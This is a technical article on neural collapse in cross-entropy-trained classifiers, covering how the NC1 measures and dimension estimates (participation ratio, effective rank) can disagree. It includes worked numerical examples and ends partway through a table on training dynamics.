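# Neural collapse and the low-dimensional features of classifiers trained with cross-entropy

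## What neural collapse is

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in the last hidden layer of neural networks trained to sort inputs into classes. Late in training, once the network labels practically every training example correctly, the vectors it computes for examples of the same class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes move into the most symmetric arrangement possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, after measuring it in image classifiers. It surprised people because a network can draw exactly the same boundaries between classes without gathering each class at a point.

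One consequence is that a network with hundreds or thousands of feature dimensions uses only about as many as there are classes. This matters most for inputs unlike the training data, because later processing can use what distinguishes those inputs only if the features capture it. Neural collapse is unrelated to "model collapse", the degradation of generative models trained on generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains the distinction.

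### The classifier and its loss

A standard image classifier consists of a deep stack of layers with one linear layer on top. The stack turns an input x into a vector h(x) of d numbers, called the penultimate features. For each of the C classes, the linear layer has a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c, and computes a score z_c = w_c·h(x) + b_c, called the logit. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

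The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With three classes and logits 2, 0 and 0, the first class gets

p_1 = e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁰) ≈ 0.79.

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the first class is correct here,

loss = −log 0.79 ≈ 0.24.

The prediction is already right, so this example adds nothing to the training error, but its loss is well above zero. Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction unchanged and lowers the loss to about 0.036, and tripling them lowers it to about 0.005. *Neural Collapse*, a review of the field by Kothapalli (2022), gives the general argument that once the correct class has the largest logit for every training example, scaling up all the logits drives the loss towards zero. Gradient descent can therefore keep reducing the loss after the training error reaches zero.

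Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what it does for a linear classifier on data that a linear rule can separate. No finite weights bring the loss to zero. The weights therefore grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while the loss shrinks in proportion to one over that number. The direction of the weights meanwhile turns, very slowly, towards the separator with the largest margin, meaning the one that stays as far as possible from the closest training points. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without any penalty on the size of the weights:

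| Epoch | Norm of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 9.1% |
| 2000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 8.92% |
| 4000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 8.9% |

Papyan and colleagues call the period after the training error first reaches zero the terminal phase of training. They treat the error as zero once training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet, the largest dataset they used. Most practical training applies weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero and so keeps them from growing indefinitely. Weight decay considerably affects whether collapse appears.

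### Spread within classes and between classes

Neural collapse describes where the training features lie. Let μ_c be the mean of h over the training examples of class c, let μ_G be the global mean, defined as the average of the C class means, and let m_c = μ_c − μ_G be the centred class mean. For simplicity, suppose all classes have the same number of examples.

The total covariance Σ_T is the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over the training set. Each deviation from the global mean splits into two pieces, h − μ_G = (h − μ_c) + m_c. When one multiplies this out and averages, the cross terms vanish, because deviations from a class mean sum to zero within the class. What remains is

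Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B.

Here Σ_W, the within-class covariance, is the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all examples, and Σ_B, the between-class covariance, is the average of m_c m_cᵀ over the C classes. The decomposition is an old result in statistics and holds for any features. Neural collapse concerns what happens to the two terms late in training.

### The four properties

NC1, variability collapse, is the statement that every feature vector converges to the mean of its class, so that Σ_W → 0. Since features can shrink or grow as a whole, Papyan and colleagues measure Σ_W relative to Σ_B, with the quantity

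(1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where † marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse that Σ_B lacks. This number has a blind spot. The pseudo-inverse is zero in every direction in which the class means do not differ, so within-class spread in those directions contributes nothing to it. Some later papers use a plainer ratio, total within-class variance over total between-class variance, which does count them. The two can disagree about the same network.

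NC2 concerns the centred class means. They converge to equal length, and every pair converges to the same angle:

cos(m_c, m_k) → −1/(C−1) for all c ≠ k.

Vectors arranged like this form a simplex frame, called a simplex equiangular tight frame or simplex ETF in the literature. With three classes, the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, for example (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The angle between any two is 120 degrees, and its cosine is −1/2, which is −1/(C−1) for C = 3. With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees. With a thousand classes, the class means are almost at right angles.

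C equally spaced directions are furthest apart when their pairwise cosine is −1/(C−1). If C unit vectors all have pairwise cosine a, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)a. This cannot be negative, so a is at least −1/(C−1), and it equals that value exactly when the vectors sum to zero. Centred class means sum to zero by construction, so once their lengths and pairwise angles are equal, the cosine must be −1/(C−1). The empirical finding in NC2 is therefore that the lengths and angles become equal.

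Because m_1 + … + m_C = 0, each centred mean is minus the sum of the others, so their span, the class subspace, has at most C−1 dimensions. If NC1 holds completely, Σ_W is zero and Σ_T equals Σ_B, which has rank at most C−1. The training features of a ResNet-18 (a common image network with d = 512) trained on ten classes would then all lie within nine dimensions. A larger d would not change this limit. If NC2 also holds, the variance is the same in each of the C−1 directions, so the effective rank, a soft count of the directions in use, equals C−1 exactly.

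All of this requires d to be at least C−1. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats the case where d is smaller, and proves for a simplified model that the class directions then settle into a Grassmannian frame, the arrangement that makes the largest correlation between any two vectors as small as possible. The paper's demonstration uses four classes in a plane. It also numbers the properties differently, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.

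NC3, self-duality, ties the linear layer to the features. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the w_c, and M the matrix whose columns are the m_c. After rescaling to unit size, the two converge to each other:

W/‖W‖ − Mᵀ/‖M‖ → 0.

The weight vector of each class comes to point along the centred mean of that class. NC4 concerns decisions. The linear layer comes to pick the class whose mean lies nearest:

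argmax_c (w_c·h + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖.

### The founding experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, ranging from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet's thousand classes. Training these 21 pairings with different learning rates produced 480 models. They did not use data augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping of the training images. Leaving it out makes zero training error easier to reach but usually lowers test accuracy.

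Each part of the pattern was measured separately during training. For equal lengths, the measure was the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean, which fell for both class means and classifier weights. For equal angles, the standard deviation of the pairwise cosines and their average distance from −1/(C−1) both fell towards zero. The trace ratio for NC1 and the squared distance between the rescaled W and Mᵀ also fell, and the share of examples on which the network disagreed with the nearest-class-mean rule went towards zero. These trends continued through the terminal phase, after the training error had reached zero.

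Researchers have no agreed threshold for how close to zero the measures must be to count as neural collapse. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, note that in practice the measures level off at small positive values, and that their scales differ from one another and between datasets. In their runs, the lowest values for NC2 and NC3 were around 0.1, while NC1 could go ten times lower. They therefore compare each value with its value at initialisation and with the best any run achieved.

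Papyan and colleagues also compared test accuracy at the start of the terminal phase with test accuracy at the last epoch. The median gain over the 21 pairings of network and dataset was 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell in three of them: DenseNet on CIFAR100, and two of the three networks on ImageNet, where ResNet went from 65.41% to 64.45% and DenseNet from 65.04% to 62.38%. DenseNet's drop on ImageNet, the largest dataset, is several times the median gain. The comparison also slightly favors the last epoch, since they chose each learning rate by its test error at the end of training. The table supports little more than the claim that accuracy usually improves slightly, with real exceptions. It cannot separate the effect of collapse from anything else that changes over those epochs, such as the growing margin that Soudry and colleagues describe.

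The 2020 paper also proposed that collapse brings "better generalization performance, better robustness, and better interpretability". Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, objected that the evidence for collapse came from the training set, while generalisation concerns new examples. They split NC1 into separate claims about training and test data and measured both. Training features collapsed in most of their settings, but VGG networks on CIFAR10 and STL10 kept a noticeable spread. Test features did not collapse. With larger training sets, test features came closer to collapse and training features moved further from it.

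Hui and colleagues argue that test examples cannot collapse to the point of their correct class for every size of training set, because a network trained on ten images would then contain a perfect classifier. A weaker version, in which each test example lands on one of the C points but possibly the wrong one, is coherent, but it also failed in their measurements. Kothapalli is less convinced by the contrast between training and test images, and observes that the test-set spread Hui and colleagues report for a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 is about the same as the training-set spread of a ResNet152 on ImageNet, which the field counts as collapse. That seems a fair complaint about thresholds, but it does little to support the claim that collapse explains generalisation, since training and test images still differ in spread within one network.

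### How the first two properties lead to the others

Papyan and colleagues argued that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2, given an assumption about how the last layer learns. One version of the argument uses the maximum-margin result. Suppose NC1 and NC2 hold exactly. The training features are then C points at the corners of a regular simplex, and gradient descent moves the linear layer toward the smallest-norm weights that keep the correct logit ahead of every other by a fixed amount.

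Swapping corners of a regular simplex is the same as rotating or reflecting it, which leaves the problem unchanged. Because the problem has only one solution for the weights, that solution must have the same symmetry. The line from the centre to corner c is the only line that stays fixed under every swap of the other corners, so the weight vector w_c points along m_c, which is NC3.

Their other version uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. A known formula then gives a best W proportional to MᵀΣ_T†. Under collapse, Σ_T has equal variance in every direction of the class subspace, so its pseudo-inverse only rescales the class means, and W is again proportional to Mᵀ.

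NC4 is then a line of algebra. The squared distance from h to a class mean is

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2 m_c·(h − μ_G) + ‖m_c‖².

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and the last is too because the centered means m_c have equal length. The class with the nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest m_c·(h − μ_G). With w_c proportional to m_c and a matching bias, that class also has the largest logit.

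The premise about the last layer is the weak point. The maximum-margin theorem covers plain gradient descent on fixed features, and Soudry and colleagues showed a toy dataset on which Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, converges to a different separator. Zhao and colleagues ran more than 3,900 training runs of small networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. For each optimizer, they selected the run with the best NC3 value among those with over 99% training accuracy. With AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights instead of through the gradient, that run had an NC1 of 0.01 and an NC2 of 0.14, as good as any optimizer achieved, but its NC3 was 0.49, against 0.10 to 0.17 for the others.

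They trace the failure to the sum of the weight vectors. Centred class means sum to zero by definition, but the w_c need not, and if they don't, NC2 and NC3 cannot both hold. Under gradient descent, the cross-entropy gradient does not change this sum, and weight decay steadily shrinks it from its initial value. With AdamW the sum grew. So two of the four properties can hold without the third, contrary to the impression the original paper left. NC4 held in their runs whenever training accuracy came near 100%, whether or not the other properties did, so NC4 alone is poor evidence of collapse.

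They also blended the two optimizers on MNIST, keeping total weight decay fixed while shifting it in steps from the AdamW form to the Adam form. The collapse measures improved smoothly, and validation accuracy hardly changed. MNIST is easy enough that there was little accuracy left to gain, but the result is consistent with the doubts that Hui and colleagues raised.

### Unfamiliar inputs and how to measure their handling

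A classifier in use also receives inputs that do not come from its training source. Researchers call inputs from the same source and classes in-distribution (ID) and the rest out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD input can differ in content, like a photograph of an animal outside the list of classes (semantic shift), or only in appearance, like a blurred photograph of a listed animal (covariate shift). *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, assigns a task to each. OOD detection means identifying inputs with semantic shift so that the system can decline to label them, and OOD generalisation means staying accurate under covariate shift.

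Work on neural collapse often uses "OOD generalisation" more broadly, to mean how well the learned features serve on new datasets or new classes. Researchers usually measure this with a linear probe. They freeze the feature map, train a new linear classifier on its features for the new classes, and measure the classifier's accuracy. Kothapalli describes one such experiment, in which Galanti and colleagues froze a network trained on some classes of Mini-ImageNet, fitted a linear classifier to five images from each of five other classes, and tested it on a hundred more from each. Low accuracy means that the frozen features do not hold the information in a form a linear layer can use.

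The difficulty of detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs depends on how much they differ from the training data. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) sorts test sets by their similarity in meaning to the training data. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the datasets NINCO and SSB-hard are near OOD, while texture patterns, handwritten digits and house numbers are far OOD.

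A detector gives each input a score, high for familiar and low for unfamiliar, and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. Two measures are standard. FPR@95 is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs. Lower is better, and an uninformative score gets 95% because it accepts both groups at the same rate. AUROC needs no threshold. *OpenOOD* (2022) interprets it as the probability that an ID input scores higher than an OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

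Papers differ on which group counts as positive. OpenOOD uses the ID inputs, while *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, uses the OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR@95 can differ. If the 95% applies to the OOD group, FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects, which is not comparable with a figure computed under the other convention.

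## How to measure the dimension of a feature cloud

Complete neural collapse would leave the features with C−1 dimensions. Real networks keep a little within-class spread, which can extend into all d directions. The measured dimension then depends on how much variance a direction needs before it counts. Common measures use different criteria for this, so they can give 9, 22, 72 or 512 dimensions for the same set of features.

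### From features to eigenvalues

Pass n inputs through the network, record the penultimate features of each, and stack them as the rows of an n × d matrix. Subtract from every column its mean, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin, and call the result H. The covariance matrix is

Σ_T = HᵀH / n.

The eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix are perpendicular directions in feature space, called principal components, and the eigenvalue λ_i is the variance of the features along the i-th component. The eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_d, sorted from largest to smallest, form the spectrum. Their sum is the total variance.

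Many programs skip the covariance and compute the singular values σ_i of H, which give the covariance eigenvalues as λ_i = σ_i²/n. The square matters when estimating the dimension, because a direction whose singular value is a tenth of the largest has an eigenvalue only a hundredth of the largest.

### Four summaries of the spectrum

The numerical rank is the number of singular values above a threshold, usually a small fraction τ of the largest:

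rank_τ = number of i with σ_i > τ·σ_1.

In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) count the directions whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold τ. They set τ to 10⁻⁴ and repeat the count at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. Each direction above the threshold adds a whole dimension, however small its eigenvalue, so the result depends on the smallest eigenvalues.

The participation ratio is

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i².

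If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio equals D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding a tiny eigenvalue ε raises the exact rank to D+1 but changes the participation ratio only by an amount of order ε. The squares in the denominator make the largest eigenvalues dominate. Directions with small eigenvalues still add to the numerator, so a large number of them together can raise the ratio.

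The effective rank treats the eigenvalues as a probability distribution, p_i = λ_i / Σ λ_j, and takes the exponential of its entropy:

erank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

Roy and Vetterli (2007) proposed the effective rank in *The Effective Rank* because ordinary rank jumps between whole numbers, which makes it hard to minimise numerically. They proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero values are equal. A direction with a share p of the variance contributes p·log(1/p) to the entropy used to compute the effective rank, so each unit of variance adds more in a low-variance direction than in a high-variance one. For any spectrum, the participation ratio is at most the effective rank.

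Both soft counts fit Del Giudice's (2020) interpretation of such indices as the number of perpendicular directions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the actual spectrum. The names can be misleading, because Truong and Phan use "effective rank" for the participation ratio, which barely changed in their networks while the numerical rank more than halved.

The last summary is the share of variance in the top k principal components,

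ρ_k = (λ_1 + … + λ_k) / (λ_1 + … + λ_d).

For a classifier with C classes, the natural choice is k = C−1. The share of variance in the top k components does not depend on how evenly the variance is divided among them or on how many directions the remainder spans. Another measure is the number of components needed to reach a given share. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) reports this number for a ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR10. In the outermost layer measured, which has 512 dimensions, the feature matrix had rank 85, and 29 components held 99.5% of the variance. Complete neural collapse would make both numbers nine.

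### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has C = 10 classes and d = 512 feature dimensions. Let the between-class covariance Σ_B have nine eigenvalues equal to 1, as a simplex frame would give, and let the within-class covariance Σ_W have the same small variance s in all 512 directions. The total covariance then has nine eigenvalues equal to 1 + s and 503 equal to s.

With s = 0.01, the nine strong eigenvalues sum to 9.09 and the 503 faint ones to 5.03, which gives a total variance of 14.12. The top nine components therefore hold 9.09/14.12, or 64%. The squares sum to 9 × 1.0201 + 503 × 0.0001 = 9.231, so

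PR = 14.12² / 9.231 ≈ 21.6.

For the effective rank, each strong direction has p = 1.01/14.12 = 0.0715 and each faint one has p = 0.01/14.12 = 0.000708. The strong directions contribute 1.698 to the entropy and the faint ones 2.584. The total is 4.282, so the effective rank is exp(4.282) ≈ 72. The faint directions contribute more than half of the entropy, though they hold only about a third of the variance.

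The usual NC1 measure, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, works out differently. The pseudo-inverse Σ_B† is 1 along the nine class-mean directions and 0 elsewhere, so the trace is 9 × 0.01 and the measure is 0.009. Repeating all this with a spread ten times smaller gives the right-hand column:

| Measure | s = 0.01 | s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) | 0.57 | 0.057 |
| Variance in the top nine components | 64% | 95% |
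| Participation ratio | 21.6 | 10.0 |
| Effective rank | 72 | 14 |
| Nonzero eigenvalues | 512 | 512 |

Truong and Phan date the onset of neural collapse to the first epoch at which NC1 falls below 0.01. The network with s = 0.01 would meet this criterion, even though more than a third of its variance lies outside the nine directions that separate the classes. Widening the network to d = 2048 with the same s leaves NC1 at 0.009, but the top nine components' share of the variance drops to 31% and the participation ratio rises to 93.

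A single number cannot summarize a spectrum with two levels like this one. The participation ratio is 22, but the spectrum has nine strong directions and 503 faint ones, so the eigenvalues themselves are worth plotting.

### What the usual NC1 measure leaves out

Written out along the eigenvectors v_1, …, v_{C−1} of Σ_B, with eigenvalues β_i, the trace is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) = Σ_i (v_iᵀ Σ_W v_i) / β_i.

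The sum leaves out the residual subspace, meaning all the directions orthogonal to the class means.

This choice was reasonable for its original purpose. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* presents the quantity as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio that can predict misclassification, and spread in the residual subspace cannot cause a classification error once the classifier weights align with the class means. The choice becomes a problem when people read a small value as proof that the features have gathered at C points.

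Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and split the within-class variance into the part inside the class subspace and the part orthogonal to it. The part inside fell steadily during training, while the orthogonal part kept growing.

The loss does not limit within-class variance when the feature dimension d is larger than the number of classes C and each class has at least two examples. The weight matrix W has only C rows, so there are directions u with Wu = 0. Moving the features of one example by +tu and those of another in the same class by −tu leaves the logits, the loss and the class mean unchanged, but the within-class variance grows without limit as t grows. This result assumes that the training objective has no penalty on the size of the features. Theorems in which full collapse is the only minimiser include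 such a penalty.

*Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) uses the plain ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) instead and lists several earlier papers that do the same. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) mainly reports the pseudo-inverse version in its experiments because that version is popular, but notes that it is harder to analyse.

The choice of measure can decide whether a network appears to collapse. In Xu and Liu's runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, the pseudo-inverse measure fell consistently across three training recipes, but the plain ratio showed no consistent trend. Both measures fell for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They attribute the difference to d/C, which is about 51 for the CIFAR10 runs and 2 for ImageNet, so residual directions take up much less of the space on ImageNet.

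The pseudo-inverse is also sensitive to rounding errors, which turn the zero eigenvalues of Σ_B into tiny positive ones. Inverting those produces very large numbers, so software discards eigenvalues below a cutoff, but the right cutoff varies with the network and dataset. Keeping exactly C−1 eigenvalues does not fully solve the problem, because genuine eigenvalues can be tiny too. In Xu and Liu's ImageNet network the 999th was about 0.002, so any within-class variance along that direction is multiplied by about 500 in the trace.

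Their replacement, the Variability Collapse Index, inverts the total covariance instead:

VCI = 1 − Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B) / rank(Σ_B).

It is numerically steadier and does not change under any invertible linear transformation of the features, but it has the same blind spot. In the worked example it equals s/(1+s), which is 0.0099 for s = 0.01, and the 503 faint directions do not affect it. Xu and Liu derived the index from the lowest squared error that a linear layer can reach on the training classes, and that error does not depend on those directions either. Measuring how much room the features leave for unfamiliar inputs requires the plain ratio or the spectrum.

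### Where the term "dimensional collapse" comes from

The term "dimensional collapse" comes from self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels, typically by making the outputs for two distorted copies of an image agree. A network can satisfy that objective by mapping every image to the same vector, a failure called complete collapse. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, prevented complete collapse on CIFAR10 by rescaling each output dimension to unit variance. With a two-dimensional output, the images' outputs then spread out along a single line, a milder failure they called dimensional collapse.

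With 128 output dimensions, the average absolute correlation between dimensions was 0.99, so the outputs varied almost entirely in one direction. A linear probe on the learned representation reached 70.85% accuracy. When the correlations were also removed, it reached 84.41%.

Jing, Vincent and colleagues took up the term later that year in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021). They found that collapse can occur even in contrastive methods, which explicitly push the outputs of different images apart. They trained one such method, SimCLR, on ImageNet for 100 epochs, computed the centred covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional outputs on the validation images, and plotted the logarithms of the matrix's singular values. Some of these values had dropped to zero. The paper is sometimes taken as the origin of the term, but it credits Hua and colleagues,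 as does *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023).

In self-supervised learning, dimensional collapse is a defect to repair, and the *Cookbook* cites work in which the rank of the representation predicts performance on later tasks well. The term has a different meaning for classifiers. Nine dimensions are enough to hold ten classes at equal distances, so a classifier that uses only nine has lost nothing it needs to separate them. Low dimension is then the expected result of successful training, and whether it does harm depends on how the features are used afterwards.

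The self-supervised measurements above also concern a different layer, the output of a small extra network called the projector, which sits on top of the representation that people reuse. According to the *Cookbook*, the representation below the projector does not collapse in this way, though Jing and colleagues found that it does when the model is trained without a projector. In a classifier, the representation that people reuse is the penultimate features.

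### One kind of collapse without the other

Exact NC1 forces dimensional collapse whenever d is much larger than C. In practice NC1 holds only approximately, and the two can come apart.

Neural collapse can occur without much dimensional collapse. In the worked example with s = 0.01, the NC1 measure is tiny, but the effective rank is eight times C−1. The same thing happens when there are more classes than feature dimensions. Xu and Liu trained two small vision transformers, with 192 and 384 feature dimensions, on ImageNet's thousand classes. All four of their collapse measures indicated that variability collapsed, but the class means span the whole feature space, so there is no residual subspace in which the features' variance could vanish.

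*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case for ResNet-50 networks (d = 2048) trained on eight datasets that each contain a single kind of image. The table lists four of the eight to show the range of results, and its last column gives the within-class share of the total variance, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_T).

| Dataset | C | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Variance in top 64 components | Within-class share |
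|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 56.8 | 98.1% | 2.0% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 99.5% | 65.1% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 119.9 | 53.5% | 89.5% |

The colon network has almost no within-class variance and an effective rank close to C−1 = 5, so it collapsed in both senses. The rock network collapsed in neither sense. The yoga network uses very few of its 2048 dimensions, but 65% of its variance lies within classes, so its features have not gathered at their class means.

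The yoga network's participation ratio of 2.1 implies that the leading direction holds at least 1/2.1, or 48%, of the variance. Differences between the class means account for only 35%, so the leading direction must include a good deal of within-class spread. The top-k share can therefore be misleading, because the top C−1 principal components coincide with the class subspace only when the class means vary more than the examples around them, and in this network they do not.

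### Choices that change the number

The first step is to centre the features by subtracting their global mean. The features of most image networks pass through a function that removes negative values, so their mean is far from the origin. Without centring, the mean adds one large eigenvalue to the spectrum. In the example with s = 0.01, suppose the global mean is perpendicular to the class subspace and its squared length is 9, equal to the whole between-class variance. Leaving it in lowers the participation ratio from 22 to 6, although the cloud has the same shape. Chun and colleagues distinguish the usual centring, which subtracts each neuron's mean over the inputs, from subtracting each input's mean over the neurons. The two give different dimensions.

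Because λ_i = σ_i²/n, the same relative threshold can give different ranks for eigenvalues and singular values. In the same example, the faint eigenvalues are 0.0099 of the largest, and the faint singular values are about 0.0995 of the largest. A cutoff at 1% of the largest therefore gives a numerical rank of 9 on eigenvalues and 512 on singular values. The effective rank also depends on the matrix, since Roy and Vetterli defined it on the singular values of whatever matrix one supplies. It is 72 for the covariance, which Yang and colleagues use, and about 417 for the feature matrix H. Readers need to know which matrix a paper used to interpret the effective rank it reports.

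Sample size matters most when n is not much larger than d. Centred features from n inputs have rank at most n−1, whatever the network does. Chun and colleagues showed that the participation ratio is biased downwards as well. If one observes P inputs and Q neurons from a much larger population, then, under some regularity assumptions,

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR_true.

If every neuron is recorded, only the 1/P term matters. A true dimension of 100 is then estimated as 50 from 100 inputs and as 99 from 10,000. A true dimension near 9 is estimated almost correctly from 1,000 inputs, although the formula assumes large dimensions and is only a rough guide there. Small samples therefore lower the estimate mainly when the true dimension is high, so using them to compare the same network before and after collapse would understate the drop.

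The effective rank is more sensitive to small samples because it depends more on faint directions. With 100 inputs, at most 90 nonzero eigenvalues are left for the example's 503 faint directions. If the top nine keep their 64% of the variance and the rest spreads evenly over those 90, the effective rank is 39 instead of 72. Truong and Phan accordingly treat their samples of 100 and 500 inputs, both smaller than their d of 512, only as stress tests. The rock dataset in the table above has 1,245 training images for 2048 dimensions. If the covariance comes from those images alone, the correction raises its participation ratio from 120 to about 133, which is too small a change to affect the comparison with the other datasets.

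Researchers also differ in which vectors they measure. There are only C logits, so their covariance has rank at most C, no matter how many directions the features use. A dimension computed on logits also gives no information about the residual subspace.

The choice of inputs also affects the measurement. Xu and Liu report that their index falls on test images too, for all three networks they checked, contrary to what Hui and colleagues concluded about test features. The disagreement may come partly from the measure, since Hui and colleagues used the plain ratio, which includes the residual directions. Xu and Liu also measured images without the random augmentation used in training, and augmented copies would probably have shown more spread.

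Yang and colleagues judge the severity of collapse by the effective rank divided by the number of classes, C, and treat values near 1 as severe. Complete collapse would leave C−1 dimensions, and dividing by C−1 instead of C makes a large difference when there are few classes. For the food dataset, where C = 67, the ratio hardly changes. For yoga, where C = 4, it rises from 1.13 to 1.51. They note that yoga's ratio is near 1 only because it has so few classes.

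## How the feature spectrum changes during training

Early in training, most of the feature variance concentrates in the C−1 directions that separate the classes. The many low-variance directions shrink later, sometimes long after the training error has reached zero. The participation ratio mostly reflects the high-variance directions, so it settles early, while the numerical rank keeps falling.

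### Strong directions first, faint directions later

Truong and Phan compared each network's feature spectrum at two points in training. The networks had five hidden layers of 512 units and classified the ten digits of MNIST. They minimised cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then squared error for 400, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Truong and Phan recorded the features at the end of the cross-entropy phase and again when NC1 first fell below 0.01, between epochs 335 and 360. They trained five networks from different random seeds and analysed the spectra of three, mainly on samples of 1,000 images.

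| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank, epoch 200 | 120 | 138 | 105 |
| Numerical rank at collapse | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Participation ratio, epoch 200 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Participation ratio at collapse | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The numerical rank included every direction whose singular value was at least a ten-thousandth of the largest, so a direction could count with only a hundred-millionth of the strongest direction's variance. Between the two checkpoints, 60 to 88 directions fell below this cutoff. The participation ratio stayed between 7 and 8, close to C−1 = 9, and 7 to 12 components held most of the variance at both checkpoints. Truong and Phan conclude that the late phase of training removes very low-variance directions and does not build the low-dimensional core.

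The training recipe comes from *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026). Rupa measured NC1 at every epoch as the plain ratio r = Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B). Truong and Phan adopted this definition, under which the worked example with s = 0.01 is far from collapsed.

The ratio also limits what the spectrum can look like. The between-class variance lies in at most nine directions, so the top nine components hold at least 1/(1+r) of the total. By a similar argument, the participation ratio is at most 9(1+r)². Rupa's values for a single network on MNIST give these limits:

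| Epoch | r | Variance in the top nine components | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.3 | at least 77% | at most 15 |
| 200 | about 0.1 | at least 91% | at most 11 |
| 310 | 0.0097 | at least 99% | at most 9.2 |

Training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 10, so the nine strong directions dominated almost from the start and the participation ratio could fall only slightly afterwards. MNIST is an easy dataset, and other networks may not develop a low-dimensional core this early. The rock network described earlier had only 54% of its variance in its top 64 components at the end of training.

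A bigger limitation is that Truong and Phan's second checkpoint comes after the switch to squared error, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of longer training from that of the new loss. Rupa trained one network on cross-entropy alone for 600 epochs, and r never fell below 0.076. The switch seems to matter a great deal in these small networks. The convolutional networks that Papyan and colleagues trained on cross-entropy did collapse, but by the pseudo-inverse measure, which is easier to satisfy.

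The NC2 and NC3 measures did not improve steadily either. In all five of Truong and Phan's networks, both reached a minimum and then rose, ending 5% to 24% above it.

Silent units are one possible mechanism for the pruning. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks on squared error, using ten seeds per dataset. Each network had six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. For each class, they counted how many units in the last hidden layer output zero for every training image of that class. On CIFAR10 the average count was 569 at initialisation, 124 partway through training and 998 at the end. On CIFAR100 it went from 819 to 227 and then to 2,278, more than half the layer.

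A unit that is inactive for a whole class adds nothing to the spread within that class. Most of these units were still active for some other class, so they could help separate the class means. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto did not measure the feature spectrum, however, so the link between inactive units and the vanishing tail is an inference.

### What sets the pace

Rupa mainly wanted to know when collapse begins. She trained fully connected networks and a ResNet-20 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 without data augmentation. In every run, she switched from cross-entropy to squared error at epoch 200. The table gives the average epoch at which the fully connected networks collapsed on MNIST. An asterisk marks settings where she relaxed the cutoff on r from 0.01 to 0.05.

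| Setting varied | Values | Epoch of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.00001, 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0005 | 380, 290, 297, never |
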